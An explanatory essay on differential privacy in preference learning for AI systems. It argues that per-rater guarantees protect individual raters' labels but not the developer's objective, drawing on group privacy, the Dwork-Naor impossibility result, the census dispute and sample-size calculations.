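# Why Differential Privacy Protects Individual Raters but Not a Designer's Aggregate Objective

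## What does differential privacy promise someone who rates an AI system's answers?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing results that come from personal data. It caps how much any one person's data can change the output, whether the output is a table of statistics or a trained AI model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Apple, Google and Meta have since adopted it, as did the US government for its 2020 census data. More recently, researchers have applied it to the judgements of raters, who compare an AI system's answers to produce training data for its developer.

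A rater's choices reveal something about the rater. Thousands of raters' choices together also reveal what the developer wants the system to do, because the developer collected them to teach it that. Differential privacy limits the first kind of disclosure. Whether it also limits the second depends on how the developer uses the ratings to train the system and on what the guarantee counts as one person's data.

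### How ratings become an objective

Suppose a developer hires 1,000 people to compare answers to medical questions. Each rater gets 50 questions, with two answers to each. One of the two answers advises the user to see a doctor, and the developer instructs raters to prefer that answer unless it is plainly worse.

One record of such data has a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a label y for the response that the rater preferred. Training on records like these goes by the name of preference learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual statistical assumption behind it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b depends only on the gap between the scores:

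P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The model therefore allows for raters who contradict each other or themselves. The chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt doesn't change them.

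Nobody observes r directly, so the developer has to estimate it. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. The developer trains a separate reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. The reward model can then score responses that no rater saw.

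The last step trains the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy should earn a high reward without drifting far from the model it started as, so the developer subtracts a penalty that grows with the drift. In the exact solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(η·r), where r is the reward and η sets how much drift the developer tolerates. At η = 1, if one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the raters in the medical project have followed their instructions, "see a doctor" becomes more likely relative to other responses in this way across all sorts of questions. Applying the formula exactly would require summing over every possible text, which is infeasible, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. A popular shortcut, direct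 preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities in place of the reward.

The sum used to fit the reward model is taken over comparisons and contains no names. A single rater can still affect the result in a way that an outsider can sometimes detect.

### What a rater may want hidden, and from whom

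A rater may want to hide how they answered, or that they took part at all. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a model's financial recommendations can expose their own strategies and appetite for risk. To find out whether someone took part, attackers can use membership inference, which tests whether a given person's data was used to train a model.

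Sometimes the sensitive information is in the text rather than the rating. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. Even without a name, these details are probably enough to identify the engineer. This puts the user who wrote the prompt at risk, and that user may not be the person who rated the answers.

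Differential privacy has two models, which differ in who adds the noise. In the central model, raters give their true answers to the developer, who adds noise to whatever it computes from them. This protects raters from people who use, download or attack the finished system, but not from the developer. In the local model, each rater adds noise before sending anything, so the developer never holds the true answers. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, argue for the local model on the ground that some raters are unwilling, or legally unable, to share raw feedback.

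The local model is less accurate than the central one because everyone's separate noise adds up, but the central model requires raters to trust whoever holds their raw data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely.

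### The definition

Call any randomised computation on the data a mechanism, M. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one protected unit. For now, let the unit be everything that one rater contributed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much one rater's data can change the probability of any outcome. For example, if Ana is a rater, the outcome might be that the finished model sends a user with a headache to a doctor. The probability of that outcome with Ana's ratings in the training data can be at most e^ε times the probability without them, plus δ, and the same limit applies in reverse. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean a stronger guarantee.

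The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. Suppose someone knows every other rater's data and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana took part. If δ = 0, seeing the output can raise their estimate to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end have not always shown meaningful privacy.

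The second number, δ, allows for rare failures of the guarantee, and setting it too high can make the guarantee meaningless. Near and Darais describe a mechanism that picks one person out of n at random and publishes their data with no noise. It satisfies the definition when δ exceeds 1/n. With 1,000 raters, a δ of 0.002 would therefore allow one rater's answers to be published in full. Practitioners avoid this by setting δ far below 1/n.

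*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) distinguishes two ways that datasets can "differ in one unit". One person's data can be added or removed, or it can be exchanged for other data. The first definition corresponds most directly to a rater's wish to hide that they took part. The second keeps the size of the dataset fixed, so a developer can announce the exact number of raters without using any of the privacy budget. Under both definitions, the guarantee holds against an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the full algorithm, and against side information that emerges years later. Older methods such as deleting names do not protect against such later information.

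### Three mechanisms

Randomised response is the oldest differentially private mechanism. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, four decades before differential privacy was defined. Suppose a survey asks a rater whether they preferred the answer that recommended a doctor. The rater flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they tell the truth. If it lands heads, they flip again and reply "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth. A rater whose true answer is yes then replies "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no replies "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero.

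Any rater can now plausibly deny that a "yes" was their true answer, but the total is still informative. If 700 of the 1,000 raters truly preferred the doctor answer, the expected number of "yes" replies is 525 + 75 = 600, and an analyst who knows the coin rule can work back from 600 to 700. Wu and colleagues use the general form of this rule, in which the rater reports the true label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), or 73% at ε = 1. They then include the flip rate in the likelihood when they fit the reward model, so that the fit accounts for the false labels.

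Fioretto and colleagues show why an exact average is unsafe even when it looks harmless. In their example, a company of 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires Rick and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now calculate that Rick earns $630,000. A suitable remedy in the central model is to add Laplace noise, a random number drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. The noise should be scaled to the most that one person could change the result.

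Suppose the 1,000 raters each score the system between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to publish the average. Changing one rater's score moves the average by at most 1/1,000, which is called the sensitivity. The developer adds random noise with a typical size of the sensitivity divided by ε, or 0.001 at ε = 1. The developer might then publish an average of 0.700 as 0.699 or 0.702, and this much noise is enough to give each rater the full guarantee.

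A neural network has no single average to blur, so private training adds noise during the learning itself. The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a gradient, the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters so that they fit the data a little better. DP-SGD changes each of these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of units, say 100 raters, and compute a separate gradient for each.
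2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed cap C down to length C.
3. Add the capped gradients together.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to the sum, on a scale proportional to C.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the parameters and start again.

Without the cap, one rater with very unusual answers could shift the sum arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide that rater's influence. The cap limits each rater's contribution to at most C, but gradients that point the same way still add up. Zhang and colleagues build on this method for preference data, averaging the gradient over each rater's comparisons so that the protection applies to the rater as a whole.

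### Post-processing and composition

Differential privacy is practical for a pipeline with several stages partly because it is immune to post-processing: once an output is private, no computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the raw data. Cho and Sun therefore add noise only while fitting the reward model, then use that model to rank answers from the original language model with no further loss of privacy. Adding noise at every stage would require the developer to split the privacy budget between stages or accept more noise overall. If a developer reuses the same ratings in a later stage without protection, this immunity no longer applies.

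The second property is composition. When several private computations use the same data, the sum of their ε values is an upper limit on the total privacy loss. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most ε = 1. DP-SGD runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one adds to the loss, so plain addition would give a limit too large to be useful. Practitioners use refined versions of the definition that allow tighter sums, then convert the result back to (ε, δ). These sums don't cover anything released without noise. If the developer also publishes exact statistics on how each rater voted, private training doesn't protect those statistics.

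### What counts as one unit

So far the unit of protection has been the rater, but guarantees often use a smaller unit. Suppose the developer in the medical project announces a guarantee of ε = 1, and the small print gives the unit as one comparison. Ana made 50 comparisons, so the guarantee for all her ratings together is only ε = 50, because ε grows in proportion to the number of units that change together. The factor e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, which is too large to be a useful limit. An attacker won't necessarily learn Ana's habits, since ε is a worst-case bound and real leakage may be much smaller. But the mathematics no longer rules it out, which defeats the purpose of using differential privacy.

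As Zhang and colleagues note, giving Ana a total ε of 1 through randomised response means dividing that budget across her 50 labels, which leaves 0.02 for each. At that level she reports the truth 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. They therefore cap gradients and add noise to them for each rater instead. A developer can also limit how many comparisons each person contributes, but Near and Darais point out that a higher limit requires more noise.

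Research on private preference learning uses several units, and a bare "ε = 1" does not distinguish between them.

| Guarantee | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label level | One label | The prompt and responses; a rater's habits across many labels |
| Tuple level | One whole record: prompt, both responses and label | A person's habits across many records |
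| User-level label | All the labels of one rater | The prompts and responses that the rater saw |
| User level | Everything one rater contributed | Whatever the other raters' data would reveal anyway |

Zhang and colleagues defend leaving the prompts unprotected, arguing that they often come from existing public collections. That is reasonable for hired raters who work through a prepared list, but not for the engineer with Parkinson's. Cho and Sun choose the tuple level with such users in mind, but it still protects only one record at a time. A patient who writes about the illness in 50 separate conversations has 50 records, so the privacy budget multiplies as it did for Ana.

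In the 2023 draft of NIST Special Publication 800-226, Near and Darais judge the choice of the unit of privacy to be in many ways more important for real-world privacy than the value of ε, and they call user-level privacy the "safest default". In one of their examples, a guarantee for each taxi trip hides one trip but can leave a passenger's home address discoverable, since the same destination keeps coming back. A guarantee for each rating can expose a rater's recurring preference in the same way. The final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues, replaced the draft in March 2025, and NIST described the changes as making the language more precise. In its glossary, which cites the publication, NIST defines the unit of privacy as "The choice of definition for neighboring datasets", so changing the unit changes the guarantee.

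Even a user-level guarantee can fall short of protecting a whole person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, notes that datasets usually identify people by account, so someone with two accounts gets a weaker guarantee than the published one. The guide also notes that some methods support guarantees for several units at once, such as a strong one for each example and a somewhat weaker one for each user. Publishing both would save raters a lot of guesswork. Differential privacy protects raters at the stated strength when the unit is the rater; otherwise, the guarantee has to be converted to a per-rater one, which may be very weak.

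### The designer's aggregate objective

The developer of the medical system wants it to send people to a doctor. The designer's aggregate objective is what the developer wants the system to do, as reflected in patterns across the ratings as a whole. A wish that did not affect the ratings is therefore not part of the aggregate objective, and if most raters misread their instructions, the ratings reflect something other than what the developer intended. The nearest formal counterpart to the aggregate objective is the score r in the Bradley-Terry model. Because real raters disagree, r describes a common tendency and may not match any one person's taste.

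The objective is written down in several places, most plainly in the rating instructions. No rater contributed them, and they are the same whether or not Ana takes part, so a guarantee about Ana's data does not affect whether they stay secret.

An observer can also learn a good deal from the choice of prompts before anyone has rated an answer, for example if almost all of them are medical questions. Label-level guarantees treat the prompts as public. A tuple-level guarantee protects each individual prompt, but it doesn't hide the fact that nearly all of them are medical.

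The choice of raters is a third way for a developer to shape the system's purpose. A developer might recruit only nurses, or might reject every applicant who disagrees with the developer's own answers to a set of test questions. Other filters use the protected data. If the developer discards raters who often disagree with the majority, one person's labels can affect whether another person's are kept, so that step must be counted against the privacy budget.

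The last part is the pattern of the labels, which is what the reward model learns. Suppose the answer that recommends seeing a doctor wins 85% of the project's 50,000 comparisons. Removing Ana's 50 choices would change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, however she voted.

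## Why does the promise not cover what the raters have in common?

Ana's choices barely affect the 85%, but a different objective would change it greatly. Suppose the developer had told raters to prefer answers that help people treat themselves at home, and the answer recommending a doctor had won only 15% of the comparisons. Most of the 1,000 raters would have to choose differently to produce that result. Differential privacy limits how much one rater can change the result. It also implies a limit on how much all of them can change it together, but with this many raters that limit is too loose to conceal the objective.

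### From the objective to the trained model

A statistician would draw the route from the developer's wish to the finished model as a chain:

θ → P_θ → D → M(D)

θ (theta) is the objective, here the preference for sending people to a doctor. P_θ is the probability distribution of ratings under this objective. For any comparison, it gives the chance that a rater who has read the instructions picks each answer, allowing for lapses and disagreements. D is the dataset the developer collects, and M(D) is the model trained on it. If the developer repeated the project with 1,000 new raters and the same instructions, D would change while θ and P_θ stayed the same.

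The definition of differential privacy applies only to the last arrow. It requires M to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs from two datasets that differ in one rater's contribution. If Ana drops out or another rater takes her place, the instructions don't change, so both datasets come from the same θ. Protecting θ would require comparing the outputs under two different objectives, which the definition doesn't do.

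Suppose the developer publishes the number of comparisons that the doctor answer won, out of 50,000, with enough Laplace noise to give each rater a guarantee of ε = 1. One rater can change the count by at most 50, so the noise is typically about 50. The true count would be about 42,500 under the original instructions and about 7,500 under the home-treatment ones. If the published figure is 42,461, anyone can tell which instructions the raters had but can learn very little about how Ana voted.

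*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) describes the protection as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose an attacker tests whether Ana took part and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ε = 1, the test can detect her at most 13.6% of the time when she did take part. This limit does not apply to a test for the instructions, which only has to check whether the published count is above 25,000. The chance that the noise pushes the count to the wrong side of that threshold is less than one in 10^150.

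This argument concerns the standard definition of differential privacy, but it also applies to any formulation in which neighbouring datasets differ in one contributor's data. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) count more than 200 formulations and insist that anyone who asks whether a method qualifies must first specify which one they mean. Definitions that protect facts about a whole group provide a different guarantee and involve different trade-offs.

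### What the developer writes into the procedure

A developer could also put part of the objective directly into the training code, for example by adding two points to the score of every response that recommends a doctor. The inequality has the same M on both sides, so this bonus, like the rating instructions, is the same with or without Ana's data, and the guarantee does not hide it.

A mechanism that ignores the ratings and prints the developer's instructions in full produces the same output for every dataset, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. It also reveals the entire objective. A small ε is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an objective is hidden.

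Researchers regard this openness as a strength. Gong (2022), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, argues that analysts need to know how the noise works to draw unbiased conclusions from the data, and that publishing the mechanism doesn't undermine the privacy it provides. Kifer and colleagues recommend that the code ideally be open source, partly so that outsiders can look for bugs. A developer can still keep its code and instructions secret, but that secrecy would depend on passwords and contracts, and adding noise to the ratings would not strengthen it.

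### Shared mistakes

The ratings may also contain patterns that the developer never wanted. Suppose a tired rater tends to choose the longer answer. If Ana alone has this habit, the cap on her gradient and the added noise will largely hide it. If nearly all the raters have it, the habit becomes part of P_θ, and the reward model learns to favour long answers just as it learns to favour doctors.

Differential privacy does not distinguish the objective from the errors the raters share. Both patterns remain when any one rater is removed, and the definition has no other test for what to hide. Someone who studies the finished model may therefore learn both together, without knowing which is which. That uncertainty might reassure a developer who wanted to conceal the objective, but it would be just as great if the model had been trained without noise.

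### Group privacy, applied to everyone

The definition does say something about larger changes, because a large change is a series of small ones. Start with a dataset D₀ and replace one rater at a time, giving D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each dataset is a neighbour of the one before it, so the guarantee applies at every step. With δ = 0,

P(M(D₀) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₁) ∈ E) ≤ e^(2ε) · P(M(D₂) ∈ E) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D_k) ∈ E)

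This result is called group privacy. A guarantee of ε for one rater gives a guarantee of kε for k raters together, just as a guarantee of ε = 1 for each of Ana's 50 comparisons gave ε = 50 for all of them.

The result is useful for small groups. Kifer and colleagues describe a release of Facebook data in which the unit of privacy was a single action, such as a click or a like. Facebook set the budget low enough that 99% of users, who had taken relatively few actions, had protection similar to a user-level guarantee. For example, a budget of ε = 0.001 per action means a total ε of at most 1 for someone with 1,000 actions and 2 for someone with 2,000.

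In *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that set out the definition, Dwork notes that the method is meant to reveal facts about large groups, so she expects its bounds to "disintegrate with increasing group size". If δ is above zero, they disintegrate sooner, because the δ terms add up along the chain to δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, this sum passes 1 when the group reaches 15 raters. Since no probability is larger than 1, the inequality then places no limit on how much the group's data can change the output.

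Now replace everybody. Let one dataset come from the doctor instructions, θ₁, and the other from the home-treatment instructions, θ₂, with n raters in each. It takes at most n replacements to get from one to the other. Because the resulting bound holds for every pair of datasets that the two objectives could produce, it also holds on average:

P(M(D) ∈ E | θ₁) ≤ e^(nε) · P(M(D) ∈ E | θ₂)

If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a rater, each replacement takes two steps and the exponent becomes 2nε.

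The bound also limits how much information the output can carry about the objective θ. To measure this, information theorists divide the output's probability under the true objective by its average probability across all the candidates, then average the logarithm of that ratio over outputs and objectives. Here the logarithm is never more than nε, so the output carries at most nε nats about θ (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

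With ten raters and ε = 0.1, nε is 1, so the output can be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely under one objective as under another. An observer who began undecided between the two could end up at most 73% sure. This protects the objective, but the developer's model has nothing else to learn from, so it is limited in the same way and hardly learns the objective.

With 10,000 raters and ε = 1, the factor is e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits. The limit on information is 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. At eight bits per character, that is 1,800 characters, enough for a page of rating instructions. The model may well reveal far less, since nε is only an upper limit. But the guarantee no longer rules anything out, even though each rater has a privacy budget that Near and Darais would class as strong protection.

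### A goal that no useful database can meet

Computer scientists knew about this limit from the start, because differential privacy grew out of the failure of a more ambitious goal. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. That guarantee would protect Ana even from conclusions about raters in general.

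Dwork uses the broadcaster Terry Gross to show why the goal is out of reach. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker who knows only that "Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman" knows little about her height. With the average from the database, the attacker can calculate her exact height, whether or not she is in the database.

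The example is odd, but *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that the problem is general. The construction needs a secret, a source of hints with access to the data, and a useful database, meaning one that gives some answers its users could not have predicted. The source derives a random-looking string of bits from those answers and uses it as a one-time pad to scramble the secret. The scrambled secret is useless by itself, but anyone who also has the database's answers can rebuild the string and unscramble it.

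A one-bit version fits the medical project. Suppose someone tells an attacker that Ana belongs to a trade union if and only if the doctor answer won most of the comparisons. If the attacker doesn't know which answer won, the attacker learns nothing about Ana from the hint. Once the developer publishes the result, even with noise, the attacker knows whether she is a member. Dwork and Naor cover noisy answers in general with a technique related to error-correcting codes, which recovers the same string from any answers close enough to the true ones.

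Dwork and Naor conclude that no useful mechanism can prevent every disclosure when attackers have outside information, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and they don't conclude that protecting data is futile. Encryption achieves something very like Dalenius's goal because it gives the intended reader a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A database has no key to separate its honest users from its attackers, so they all receive the same answers. An AI system that anyone can use has no such key either. It gives the same medical advice to a patient with a headache and to a rival company that wants to know what its developer trained it to do.

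Dwork says the impossibility result motivated differential privacy. She and Frank McSherry replaced the absolute goal with a relative one. Bad disclosures can still happen, but they must be almost equally likely whether or not a given person takes part.

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) use the standard example of a hypothetical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that reads it may raise a smoker's premiums, and the smoker may decide to quit. Others know more about him after the study, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so differential privacy doesn't treat that conclusion as a leak of his data.

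The developer's objective corresponds to the link between smoking and cancer in the study. The developer collected the ratings to convey that objective, and any one rater could leave without changing it. A privacy method that suppressed it would defeat the purpose of collecting the ratings.

### Guessing the secrets of people who took no part

The remaining inferences can be uncomfortably precise, though the smoking example makes them sound harmless. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2018) describes an attack he first circulated in 2010. The attacker wants to guess a private fact about someone, such as their marital status, from facts that are easier to observe, such as their sex and education. To do this, the attacker asks a differentially private database how many people have each marital status, and how many people of each status have each level of education, type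 of job and so on.

The attacker uses these noisy counts to build a naive Bayes classifier, a simple machine learning method. For each possible marital status, the classifier multiplies the share of people who have that status by the share of those people who have each of the target's observable traits. It then picks the status with the highest product. Each person affects only a handful of the counts, so for ε between 0.1 and 1 the noise is in single or double digits. That is enough to hide any one person's contribution but makes little difference to counts in the thousands.

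Cormode tried the attack on a census-style survey of 30,718 adults and a survey of 10,108 internet users. In the first survey, an attacker who always guessed the most common answer would be right 13% of the time for occupation, which had 14 options, and 45% of the time for marital status, which had seven. As Cormode added noise, his classifier lost accuracy only gradually, and still had what he calls "non-trivial accuracy" at ε = 0.01, a much stricter setting than most developers would consider.

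The attack was more worrying where the classifier was confident. Cormode found that when it gave one answer a probability above 80%, its predictions were in some cases 85% accurate. In the first survey, it was this confident about marital status for more than 8,000 people, or about a quarter of the adults, but about occupation for only about 1%, so the risk depends heavily on what the attacker wants to learn.

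Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose data he had left out when building it, and it was about as accurate for them as for everyone else. Because the classifier was built without their records, adding noise to those records could not have protected them.

Cormode agrees that none of this contradicts differential privacy, but he objects to concluding that it therefore isn't an attack. He says that whether something is an attack is "in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who is confident of knowing someone's secret doesn't care whether that person took part in the survey, and the victim may not care either. He also answers readers who find the Terry Gross example silly, arguing that nobody needs a strange hint about Lithuanian women if they can assume that Gross's height is related to her age, sex and ethnicity in the same way as other people's.

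His experiments used short tables of categories, so we can't tell from them how well the attack would work on a reward model. The reasoning still applies to raters. If a developer recruits only nurses, the reward model becomes a reasonable guide to how nurses would answer, including those who have never heard of the project.

### The census dispute

The same disagreement arose over the US census in 2021. On 28 April the Census Bureau released demonstration data from its new differentially private system and gave the public a month to comment. Kenny, Kuriwaki and four colleagues used the data to test how well an analyst could predict voters' race.

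Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, predicts a voter's ethnicity from how common their surname is in each ethnic group and which groups live in their census block. It has legitimate uses. Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, explained in a post about the paper that lawyers in voting-rights cases need evidence that race is correlated with the choice of candidate. Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Across three main racial and ethnic groups, predictions from the differentially private data appeared as accurate as those from the 2010 census data. They concluded that the new system "may not provide universal privacy protection".

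Ten specialists, including Dwork, Naor and Roth, replied sharply in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun et al., 2021), arguing that the result shows the system working as intended. They return to the smoking example with Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker whose raised risk of cancer can be inferred from research done before he was born. To call this a violation of his privacy, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They also point out that the prediction of race is based on a name and address, so it may change if a voter moves across the country, even though the voter's race does not.

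*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* gives an even simpler example, which is to guess that each person belongs to the majority race or ethnicity of their census block. The guess is right about 75% of the time, and the method covers 98% of people. The note calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Bureau intends its figures to reveal the majority group in a block.

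Kenny and his co-authors later accepted that accurate predictions of race don't violate differential privacy, but maintained that such predictions still make it easier to discover information the Bureau had set out to protect. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "privacy", which most people who fill in a census form will understand more broadly than mathematicians do. But it is weak evidence that the noise failed, because the predictions depend on the make-up of whole neighbourhoods, and a system that hid this would be of little use for drawing electoral districts.

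### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised a more technical objection in their 2011 paper *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They argued that deleting a person's record may not delete the evidence about that person, because other people's records can depend on the deleted record.

Suppose ten people share a house, and a disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. A health authority publishes the number of cases in the house, adding noise with a typical size of 1 to give each resident a guarantee of ε = 1. If the published figure is 9.6, all ten residents are almost certainly ill. The figure reveals each resident's illness even though the full guarantee holds for each of them. This is consistent with group privacy, because the combined factor for ten people at ε = 1 is e^10, or about 22,000.

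The general theorem is that no method can offer both usefulness and privacy, in this broad sense, without assumptions about how the data came about. If the output is informative enough to distinguish between some datasets, those datasets could also differ in a sensitive fact, which the output would then reveal. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's proof closely resembles Dwork and Naor's, except that it links the secret to the useful answer within the data instead of through outside information.

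Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* makes the same objection and introduces a variant called dependent differential privacy. McSherry objected in the comments to a sentence about what differentially private mechanisms assume about the data. The defenders of the definition are right about the mathematics. The definition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets and doesn't require the records to be independent. If ten records are correlated, the inequality still holds for each one. But correlation weakens the inference from "nobody can tell whether my record is there" to "nobody can find out about me".

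Kifer came to describe the limit much as the defenders do. In their 2020 guidelines, Kifer and colleagues compare a world in which an analyst uses your data with one in which the same analysis goes ahead without it. Differential privacy should make you almost indifferent between the two, but it doesn't promise that you will like either. Their examples include a person's genome, which contains information about close relatives, and Facebook "likes", which are correlated with sexual orientation, religion and politics. A researcher could learn those correlations with full differential privacy and then apply them to anyone whose likes are public.

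In preference learning, the correlation between records is deliberate, because the developer gives all the raters the same instructions so that their answers will agree. Someone who learns that raters choose the doctor answer 85% of the time can guess that Ana chose it in a typical comparison, and will usually be right. But the guess reveals little about Ana herself, because most people in her place would have followed the instructions too.

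The risk is greater when raters have something in common that the developer didn't ask about. Suppose all the raters are nurses from one hospital, and their ratings reveal that staff there routinely ignore a safety guideline. The finding would cast suspicion on every nurse at the hospital, including those who turned the work down. Under the privacy guarantee, any one of them could reasonably be indifferent about taking part and still wish the developer had never run the project.

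## How many raters does it take to learn the objective privately

The nε limit only caps how much can leak, so a developer can't use it to find how many raters are enough to learn the objective. Statisticians have worked out that number for a choice between two objectives, and they know roughly how it grows for a full reward model.

### One question, 10,000 raters

Suppose 10,000 raters each choose once between two answers, A and B, and 60% of the population they come from prefers A. Each rater replies through the two-coin version of randomised response, so each report is true with probability 3/4 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The expected share of reports for A is

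0.60 × 3/4 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.55

An analyst who knows the coin rule can reverse it by doubling the reported share and subtracting 50 percentage points, which turns 55% back into 60%.

The estimate isn't exact, because another 10,000 raters would give slightly different reports. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is about 0.5 points for the reported share. Doubling the share doubles the error, so the estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 0.5 points if everyone had told the truth. The analyst can still be practically certain that most people prefer A, since the estimate would have to be off by about ten standard errors for the true share to be below 50%.

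Doubling the standard error is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the raters. Wu and colleagues describe the effect of randomised response as a fall in the effective sample size from n to n · [(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)]². At ε = ln 3 the multiplier is 1/4, so 10,000 randomised answers give about as much information as 2,500 true ones. A developer can make up the loss by recruiting more raters.

Recruiting more raters doesn't make any one report more reliable. Even with a million raters, an observer who knows the 60% figure and sees a particular rater report A should raise the probability that this rater prefers A from 60% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the rater reports B, the probability should fall to 33%.

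If the survey is repeated with ten raters, each one has exactly the same protection, but the standard error of the estimate is about 31 points. A majority of the reports favours the wrong answer in 26% of surveys, and the reports tie in another 23%. About one survey in ten produces eight or more reports for A, and the analyst's formula then returns an impossible share of at least 110%. Even without the coins, ten truthful raters would give a standard error of 15 points and a wrong majority 17% of the time.

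In the central model, the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/(nε) to the published share. For 10,000 raters the scale is 0.009 points, which is negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error of 0.5 points. For ten raters the scale is 9 points, and the combined standard error is about 20 points, well below the local model's 31 points.

### Telling two objectives apart

Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, calculate how many people a private test needs to distinguish between two explanations of the data. Suppose that under one objective a share (1 + α)/2 of raters prefers A, and under the other a share (1 − α)/2 does. An α of 0.2 means 60% against 40%. In the central model, the number of raters has to be on the order of

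1/α² + 1/(αε)

and no private test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The 1/α² is what the test would need without any privacy. The rest is due to the noise. As the developer recruits more raters, the winning answer's lead grows in proportion to αn, while the noise on the count stays at about 1/ε. The lead overtakes the noise when n is around 1/(αε).

The local model requires more raters. *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (Pensia, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for two-way choices the number needed scales as 1/(α²ε²) when ε is at most 1, and randomised response achieves this rate. For small ε, randomising the answers shrinks the difference between the two objectives to about ε/2 times its true size. The number of raters rises with the inverse square of that difference, which is why ε appears squared.

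These rates leave out constants, but for a simple count it is easy to put them back. With a 60–40 split, a developer who wants a 95% chance of identifying the majority answer needs roughly this many raters:

| ε | Developer adds noise to the count | Each rater randomises their answer |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 73 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 260 | 27,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,300 | 2.7 million |

At small values of ε, making it ten times smaller multiplies the central figure by about ten and the local figure by 100.

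In the central model, noise raises the number of raters needed by the smallest proportion when the objective is subtle. Detecting a 51–49 split takes about 6,800 raters without noise and 7,500 with central noise at ε = 0.1, an increase of about a tenth, whereas the same noise quadruples the number for a 60–40 split. The subtle objective takes thousands of raters to detect even without noise, and the added noise is small relative to a count that large. The noise has a much larger effect in the local model, where detecting the 51–49 split at ε = 0.1 takes about 2.7 million raters.

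The best central test, according to Canonne and colleagues, scores each answer by how much likelier it is under one objective than the other. It limits each score to a range set by ε, adds noise to the total and uses the result to choose between the objectives. The limit serves the same purpose as the cap on gradients in DP-SGD. For the 60–40 split, each answer is 1.5 times as likely under one objective as under the other, so the size of its score is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. If ε is larger than that, no score reaches the limit, and privacy raises the number of raters needed by at most a constant factor.

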